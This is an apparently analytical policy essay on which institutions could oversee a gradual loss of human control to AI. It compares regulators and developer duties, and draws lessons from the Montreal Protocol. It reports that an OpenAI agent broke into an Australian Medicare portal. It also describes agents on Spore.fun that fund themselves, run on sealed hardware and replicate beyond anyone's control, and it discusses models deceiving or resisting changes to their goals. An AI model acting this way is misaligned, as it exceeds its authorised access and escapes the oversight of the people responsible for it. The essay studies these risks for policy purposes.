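Military users face fewer outside checks. The AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so governments make their own rules. In the United States, a 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive would not cover a system that is not a weapon, such as one that plans supply routes and recommends closing a depot.

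British rules from 2024 are broader. They cover all AI in the Ministry of Defence and require each of its main organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. But these officers answer within the ministry, and Parliament sees only part of the evidence.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for over a decade. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that called for further consultations. The more detailed talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block a result. A group of experts was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Even a strict agreement on weapons would not cover planning, intelligence and logistics, where commanders may come to depend on AI long before they hand over the decision to fire.

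### When four sound plans fail together

Suppose one AI supplier serves all four sectors. Each regulator asks for a plan in case the supplier fails, and each sector's plan is to hire 1,000 temporary specialists to do the work by hand. The country has 2,500 such specialists, so each plan passes inspection on its own. But if the supplier fails, the four sectors will need 4,000 specialists at once, 1,500 more than the country has.

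Automation can make the shortage worse. As employers need fewer specialists, fewer people train for the work, and the 2,500 might shrink to 900. At that point even a single sector could not carry out its plan, and a regulator who relied on last year's inspection wouldn't know.

Somebody has to add the plans together to discover the problem. Several bodies with a wider view now exist, and they differ a good deal in what they are required to look for.

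### Bodies with a wider view

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must also deal with "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines broadly enough to include harm to "society as a whole". But the risk has to be specific to the capabilities of those models, so the definition is a poor fit for a slow loss of human influence through thousands of ordinary business decisions, many of them involving quite modest systems. The code of practice for developers lists loss of control as a risk, but defines it as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition probably wouldn't cover a ministry that could shut its model down but couldn't function without it.

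The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises the government. It has considerable technical expertise, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily and it can't order them to do anything. Its tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how much a hospital or a newspaper depends on that model, and the institute has no legal duty to find out.

In the United States, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists religious organisations and infrastructure providers among the groups it will consult. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities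 and recommend the federal government's role. The force will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and suggest improvements under existing legal powers.

The Force's membership is unusually wide. Besides Clayton, it includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. The head of that office could, in principle, find out how many officials AI has replaced and whether anyone is left to do their work. But the Force's task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it may be slow to conclude that agencies should use less of it. The Dutch economics ministry had a similar conflict of interest over gas. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting the Force as a conventional regulator, and according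 to The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, Trump has not said what powers it will have. This could change, as Clayton has said that the Force will explore what Congress might do.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest scope. The General Assembly created the 40-member panel in 2025 to review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It could examine how losses of human control in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. But it cannot prescribe policy in its yearly report, and its remit excludes military uses of AI.

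The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for handling incidents. Such a channel suits sudden events, such as an AI system attacking another country's networks, but a gradual loss of control might never produce an incident to report. The political commitment also looks uncertain, since Cybernews reports that Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with President Xi on governing AI.

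### What the UK's Chronic Risks Analysis says about AI

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which is meant to show how slow risks combine, devotes four pages to the effects of AI, mainly the most advanced systems. It covers bias, privacy, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and lost jobs. For the longer term, it describes the number of jobs AI will displace or create as uncertain, and warns that an arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. A diagram links AI to seven other risks, including organised crime and biological attack.

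The AI entry does not mention people losing control over institutions, but the analysis contains parts of the argument for that danger without connecting them. The AI entry says that automation could reduce income tax revenue as fewer people work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same change would give states less reason to listen to their citizens. A separate entry on global technology companies suggests that a few of them might threaten to leave unless governments lower taxes and loosen regulation, "potentially weakening governmental control". The AI entry adds that owning advanced AI makes these companies even more powerful. Together, these passages describe a state that loses revenue from workers while it grows more dependent on a few firms.

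For AI, the examples of existing remedies are the AI Security Institute, a laboratory for AI in the health service, and another for AI and cyber security. All three provide expertise. The government plans a new edition before the next general election and could use it to connect the entries.

### How the bodies compare

The table applies the four-part test to gradual loss of control as a whole, so a body with a strong mandate in its own field can still fail the first condition.

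| Body | Duty to judge the combined effect | Authority | Means | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | Only for financial stability | Strong over banks | Strong | Parliament |
| Financial Stability Board | Only for financial stability | None that binds | Members' data and experts | Member governments, through the G20 |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Only for large platforms and search engines | Can fine them | Audits and platform data | European Parliament and courts |
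| Ofcom | None | Over some uses of AI in its sectors | About 60 AI specialists | Parliament |
| Audit offices | None, but may choose to examine it across government | None | Access to official records | Usually parliament |
| Data protection authorities | None | Can stop unlawful use of personal data | Limited for such a wide field | Parliaments and courts |
| Defence ministries | Only for their own forces | Full over those forces | Strong | Ministers; parliaments see only part |
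| EU AI Office | Only for risks specific to powerful models | Over developers, through the Commission | Technical staff | European Parliament, through the Commission |
| AI Security Institute | None | None | Strong technical staff | A minister |
| Super Intelligence Force | One report on risks and opportunities | No powers announced | Staff of several agencies | The president |
| UN scientific panel | Reviews research, except on military uses | None | 40 experts | General Assembly |
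| US-China dialogue | None | None of its own | Officials of both countries | Each government separately |

None of the public bodies in the table meets all four conditions. Those that can give orders cover only one sector or one kind of product, and those with a wider view can only advise. As with antimicrobial resistance, only a government as a whole has enough power to act within its own country.

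### The proposal for a single regulator

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law and a single, independent body to oversee AI in the UK. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee argues that current laws mostly apply when somebody uses AI, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wants the new body to be able to test systems, ban them or order their withdrawal, punish companies that break its codes, and order remedies for individuals. High-risk systems would need approval before use.

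The committee's proposal would give a UK body real authority over AI in every sector. The body would also have to monitor AI's harms and risks generally, which comes closer than any other proposal here to a duty to look at the risks as a whole. The committee also wants to prohibit developing very powerful systems that might evade human control. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee's report cites an OpenAI security incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI can ignore or override instructions.

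Such a body could still miss a gradual loss of control. The committee wants lighter rules for low-risk systems, which is sensible when each system is considered on its own. But the rota planner, the loan model and the news selector might all count as fairly low-risk, and people could lose influence because there are many such systems and they replace staff. Satellite licences have the same weakness. The new body would need a duty to assess the combined effect of these systems, and a way to tighten the rules for low-risk ones if that effect became worrying.

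The committee insisted that a "human in the loop" isn't enough if that person has no meaningful influence. This position would help in the port town's benefits office, where officers have too little time to check each case, because a regulator could treat their approval as a formality and require the office to change the process.

A second parliamentary committee reached a similar conclusion but put more emphasis on developers. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the business and science committee wants a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause risky training or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would provide evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Ministers would therefore have to answer to Parliament if they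 set a limit too loosely.

The government was due to reply to the human rights committee by 14 November 2026. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### The case for leaving it to the sectors

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI. It reports that the three regulators who gave evidence were cautious about a single regulator and preferred a body that coordinates the existing ones. Existing regulators have specialist knowledge, such as what a bad bank loan looks like or how a hospital makes mistakes. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, similarly warn that a central body could lack such knowledge and apply the same rules to very different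 uses.

Money may also be a greater obstacle than the law. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called a 35 per cent cut. A new regulator could compete with the existing ones for funds and the few people who understand both AI and a particular industry.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended the present system by arguing that governments regulate specific harms better than general ones. In his evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcribed in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he welcomed the shift in international discussions from very long-term questions to harms people experience now, such as threats to children. He has a point, because a general duty can be hard to enforce. Suppose a law required a regulator to "preserve human control" and a bank then let AI decide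 90 per cent of its loans, with fewer errors than before. The bank could reasonably ask which rule it had broken, and a court would have little basis for deciding.

But a gradual loss of control is hard to turn into a list of specific harms, because each step may leave customers and citizens better off at the time. The minister's approach would therefore tend to leave it out, even if the sector regulators did their work well. Cooperation among them does not solve this either. Four British regulators, including those for finance, communications and personal data, already meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum has joint teams and shares knowledge, but it has no powers of its own and does not cover defence.

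A narrower duty would be easier to enforce than a general one. Parliament could require large banks, platforms and public agencies to report how long they would need to take important work back from AI, and which staff and suppliers they would rely on. One body could combine the answers and publish the result. If it found that four sectors were counting on the same 2,500 specialists, their regulators would have to change the plans or explain publicly why not. Defence would be hardest, because the armed forces would have to show their plans to somebody outside the ministry.

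## Do AI developers give this threat an owner that older threats lacked?

AI developers are few and easy to name, so a government could start with them instead of asking every bank, newspaper and ministry how it would manage without AI. Antibiotic resistance has no such starting point, because millions of doctors, patients and farmers contribute to it. AI developers already have some of what an owner needs, but no law gives them a duty to deal with AI's combined effect on institutions, and their customers make many of the important decisions.

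### Why developers look like owners

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and three of them dominate the business market. A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps control of it after selling access, and can change it for every customer overnight, block certain uses or withdraw it.

A developer can also decide who gets access to its models. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic still allowed only selected partners, such as big technology companies and banks, to use its Mythos model, although it had just added another 150 organisations.

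Developers may see more of the problem than any sector regulator. If one developer supplied AI to the bank, the newspaper, the benefits office and the military staff in the invented port town, it could see from its records that all four were handing more decisions to AI, unless its contracts kept it from looking. It could also require customers to work without AI for one week a year, to check that they still can. A few developers could apply such a rule to thousands of organisations.

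Under the four-part test, a large developer has the means and a fair amount of authority over its customers. But it has no duty to use either for this purpose, and it answers mainly to its shareholders.

### How the Montreal Protocol used producers

Governments have dealt with one global threat, the destruction of the ozone layer, largely by regulating producers. The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that it was being destroyed by CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Hundreds of millions of people used these products, but only a few companies made the gases. One of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

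The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits each country's production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 has a consumption of 80 tonnes, whoever uses the substances. Officials can check this from factory and customs records without inspecting refrigerators. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

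Having few producers made the treaty easier to enforce, but it wasn't enough to bring it about. Production was already concentrated in 1974, yet DuPont opposed international limits until 1986. By then, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger hard to ignore. The large producers were also working on substitutes they could sell.

The treaty's design helped too. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so producers gained little by moving there. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and, later, money from the fund that Weldon and colleagues suggest copying for new antibiotics. Expert panels reviewed the evidence regularly, and governments went from halving CFC production to ending nearly all of it.

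Even then, somebody had to keep monitoring emissions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had started rising again. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

Regulating producers would control less of the harm from AI than it did from CFCs. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it, so limiting tonnes limits damage. But the same AI model might help radiologists check scans in one hospital and replace them in another, even if both hospitals buy the same amount of it. There may also be no good substitute for AI. People bought refrigerators to keep food cold, which other gases could also do. Many organisations buy AI to employ fewer people, so a version that left the staff in place would not do what they bought it for.

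### What developers must do now

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

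Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which most of the large ones have signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in another way. The code treats loss of control as people losing command of a model, and links this to behaviour by the model such as deceiving people, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals. The system in the port town's benefits office would pass a test for such behaviour, because it does what it is told. Under the code, developers are also meant to consider other risks, including risks to society as a whole. A conscientious developer could therefore examine how far its customers depend on its model, but would have little reason to include the effects of its competitors' models.

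Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A gradual loss of control could do far more harm than that and still fall outside the definition if the harm were spread across many smaller incidents.

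New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. It also sets up a state office to assess large developers and report every year. The office could eventually look at wider effects. AEI argues that transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable, and a legislature could later require developers to report on dependence on AI as well.

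A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This threshold makes sense for dangers from one very capable model, but it would not cover a hundred smaller models trained with 10^24 calculations each, even if they did most of the work in a country's banks and ministries.

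The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Signatories promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company's audit may measure something different.

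In December the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and to aim for the board committees to meet by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This makes each company accountable for its own models, but the body it answers to is its own board.

Leading developers have also written safety frameworks, which say what they will test for and which safeguards they will add as models become more capable. These mostly deal with sudden and severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 reserved its closest tracking for risks that met several criteria, including that the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of control might not meet that criterion until it was too late to prevent.

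None of these laws and commitments requires a developer to examine the combined effect of many lawful uses of AI. They address whether a model is dangerous or something has gone wrong, and in the port town neither would be true.

### Why customers matter more than models

Someone in the benefits office decided to let AI assess claims, and someone else decided not to replace the officers who left. The developer enabled both decisions but made neither. Deployers know which tasks they have handed over and how many experienced staff remain, so they are better placed than the developer to notice that they are losing control. They can also take those tasks back while they still have the experienced staff.

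Making AI models safer would not do much to prevent gradual loss of control, because a model that makes fewer mistakes and never deceives anyone is a better replacement for an official. If developers' safety teams succeed at their current work, they could therefore speed up delegation. Their work would still be worthwhile, because an institution that depends on AI is better off if the AI is honest.

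Developers also earn more when customers delegate more. Suppose a developer charges a benefits office £1 for each claim its AI decides, and the AI decides a million a year. The office could keep its officers in practice by giving them 20 per cent of the claims, but the developer would lose £200,000 a year, so its sales staff are unlikely to suggest it. If the developer insisted on it, the office could buy from a competitor that didn't. User approval won't correct this either, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they risked handing over too much.

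Withdrawing a model also gets harder as customers come to depend on it. A supplier can switch off a hospital's faulty system for a month if staff can run the wards by hand. Otherwise, the shutdown may hurt more patients than the fault would. Withdrawal, the developer's strongest power, is therefore least useful when an institution has lost control.

Another objection to making developers the owners is that a company telling ministries how many staff to employ would have a great deal of influence over government, and voters could not remove it. Developers could reasonably provide data and follow rules that somebody else sets. But if they set the rules themselves, they would take over some of the control people fear losing.

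### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a model only if nobody else has a copy. Once it publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, alter them and run the result. Small changes need only one graphics card. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, point out that altered versions appear within days of a release, and that the original developer cannot filter or monitor how people use them.

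Publishing a model's weights leaves the developer with less control, but there are good reasons to do it. It can give deployers more control, since a bank that runs the model on its own computers doesn't depend on a supplier that might raise prices or shut down. It also lets outside researchers examine how the model works.

Hu and Rong focus mainly on decentralised AI, which people develop or run on networks that no single party controls. They argue that nearly all proposals for governing AI assume somebody can receive an order and carry it out, and that this assumption can fail in two ways. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a person or company responsible for the system. In an incapacitation gap, the authorities know who is responsible, but that person or company can't change or stop the system.

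Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service that hides who is paying whom in cryptocurrency by mixing many people's payments. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison. Hu and Rong conclude that the punishment had no effect on the software, which kept running on the Ethereum blockchain, a record that computers around the world maintain together. Governments could not shut the service down, but Hu and Rong also cite research that found its transactions fell sharply after the United States imposed sanctions, because intermediary companies complied with them.

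Some AI systems already have both gaps. Agents on the platform Spore.fun issue their own cryptocurrency, use it to pay for computing, and launch new agents without anyone's approval. They run on sealed hardware, so even the people who started them cannot inspect or stop them. Hu and Rong report that the agents have produced five generations.

The table applies the conditions that Hu and Rong consider necessary for ordinary regulation to three ways of running AI.

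| Condition | Model that its developer hosts for a bank | Open-weight model that a bank runs itself | Self-funding agent on a decentralised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can receive an order | The developer and the bank | The bank | Perhaps nobody |
| Regulators can see whether it complies | Yes, from records | Yes, from the bank's records | Hardly, if the hardware is sealed |
| Some authority has jurisdiction | Usually | Usually | Unclear |
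| Obeying the order changes the system | Yes | Yes, if the bank obeys; the original developer can't help | No |

Most of the AI in banks, newspapers and ministries belongs in one of the two middle columns. Even if a bank downloads its model from an anonymous programmer, the financial regulator can still reach the bank. Hu and Rong's argument therefore doesn't explain why nobody is responsible for the decline of the port town, where every office has an address and an overseer. Nobody there has a duty to look at the combined effect, just as an orbit can become overcrowded even though every satellite in it has a licence.

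The idea of an incapacitation gap is still useful for ordinary institutions if we extend it beyond what Hu and Rong describe. A minister may have the legal power to switch off a benefits system but be unable to use that power because the payments would stop. Here the gap comes from dependence on the system and requires no special software.

Hu and Rong want to build limits into the networks on which decentralised agents operate. One draft standard for Ethereum, for instance, would let other users discover an agent only if it had registered. Another would release payment for an agent's job only after an evaluator had confirmed the work. Neither standard is in wide use, and agents could avoid both by moving to another network. Hu and Rong also worry about who would authorise the people writing such rules. The limits might help with agents like those on Spore.fun but would do little to help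 a ministry that has lost its staff.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

A recent case in Australia shows why it helps to have a named developer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that can use websites and software by itself. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient records.

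The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by e-mailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear.

The hearing produced information and promises. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. By then, the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the annual budget of Britain's Equality and Human Rights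 Commission in less than two months.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was then voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government announced that it would make reporting compulsory and create an AI safety regulator. It plans to introduce the law in 2027.

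So a foreign company had to explain itself in public within four months, and the government promised new rules a month later. No company or ministry has had to account in the same way for the worldwide spread of *mcr-1*. But the inquiry concerned an incident with a specific date and a damaged party, in which a system had done something its makers had not intended, and the company was willing to report itself.

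Suppose the agency running Medicare had instead let AI decide another 10 per cent of claims each year. After nine years, AI would be deciding 90 per cent of them. At some point the agency would have lost the ability to do the work itself, but probably nobody could say when. If parliament questioned the developer and the head of the agency, neither would have an obvious mistake to apologise for. The developer could truthfully say that the agency had asked for every extension and that errors had fallen, and the head of the agency could add that each extension had saved money.

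Parliaments sometimes investigate trends. The Public Accounts Committee held a hearing on antimicrobial resistance without waiting for a particular outbreak, but it had figures from an audit report. A committee investigating dependence on AI would need similar figures, and developers could supply some of them from the kind of records OpenAI is now searching. A duty to report incidents would not require developers to supply these figures, because a steady rise in delegation to AI isn't an incident.

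### Which part of ownership each proposal supplies

Australia is considering criminal liability for AI developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a government-commissioned review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would give developers a strong reason to prevent another breach like the one at Medicare, but it would not cover cases where a model behaves well and people gradually forget how to do the work it has taken over.

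Civil liability, under which injured people sue for compensation, can deal more easily with harm that several companies cause together. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let a woman sue several makers of the drug DES, which her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she couldn't show which of them had made the pills. Each maker could have to pay in proportion to its market share. If courts treated the port town's losses of £10 million the same way, a developer with half the market would pay £5 million. But the DES makers had all sold the same harmful drug, while the town would still have to prove that the AI systems were at fault, even though they had all worked as intended.

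Duties on deployers would apply where the decisions are made. A law could require large banks and public agencies to keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI, and to prove it in regular exercises. Each deployer would answer to its usual regulator, though only for its own operations. Such duties can be hard to keep in place. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had tested it, the state replaced it with a law based on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The FRONTIER Act would leave rules for deployers to the states.

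A levy on automated decisions could pay for the reserve staff. If the four sectors in the earlier example were short of 1,500 specialists, and each cost £60,000 a year, the bill would be £90 million a year, or 3 pence per decision across 3 billion decisions. A charge this small would hardly slow automation, but it would give somebody the money to prepare for its failure. A larger charge might slow automation, but the state would come to rely on the revenue.

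Some people would rather slow AI development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that a newly elected member of Congress has called for a pause, and that members of both parties are interested in mandatory safety frameworks for the most advanced models. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, so the leading companies would have to agree on a pace. Competition law limits such agreements, and companies in other countries might not join, so governments would probably have to take part.

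Joint pacing would mainly provide time. If a ministry needs four years to reorganise its work and train people to supervise AI, but systems that can replace its staff are two years away, halving the pace of development would give it just enough time. The ministry would still have to use that time well. Customers could also go on replacing staff with existing models, which may be good enough for many routine jobs.

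| Proposal | Duty | Authority | Means | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | To prevent harm from its own models | None added | None added | Courts, once someone proves harm |
| Australia's planned regulator | To oversee security and identify serious risks | Penalties for developers | Tests by the country's AI Safety Institute | The government |
| Duties on deployers | To stay able to do their own essential work | Over their own staff and systems | Deployers pay | Their usual regulators |
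| Levy on automated work | None added | Can make automation dearer | Money for reserve staff | Parliament, for how it is spent |
| Joint pacing | To keep to the agreed pace | Over new models, if governments enforce it | Time to prepare | Other developers, or governments |

The proposals would work better together. Deployers could keep reserve staff, a levy could help pay for them, and developers could report how much work their customers hand over to AI. Somebody would still have to compare the results across sectors and tighten the rules if people were losing control anyway. The Australian regulator comes closest to having this role, and its duty to identify serious risks might cover it if the law says so.

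Legislators may be reluctant to make anyone responsible for this threat, even in their own ranks. After the American elections of November 2026, some Democrats favoured a special committee on AI that would cut across the existing ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that several incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.
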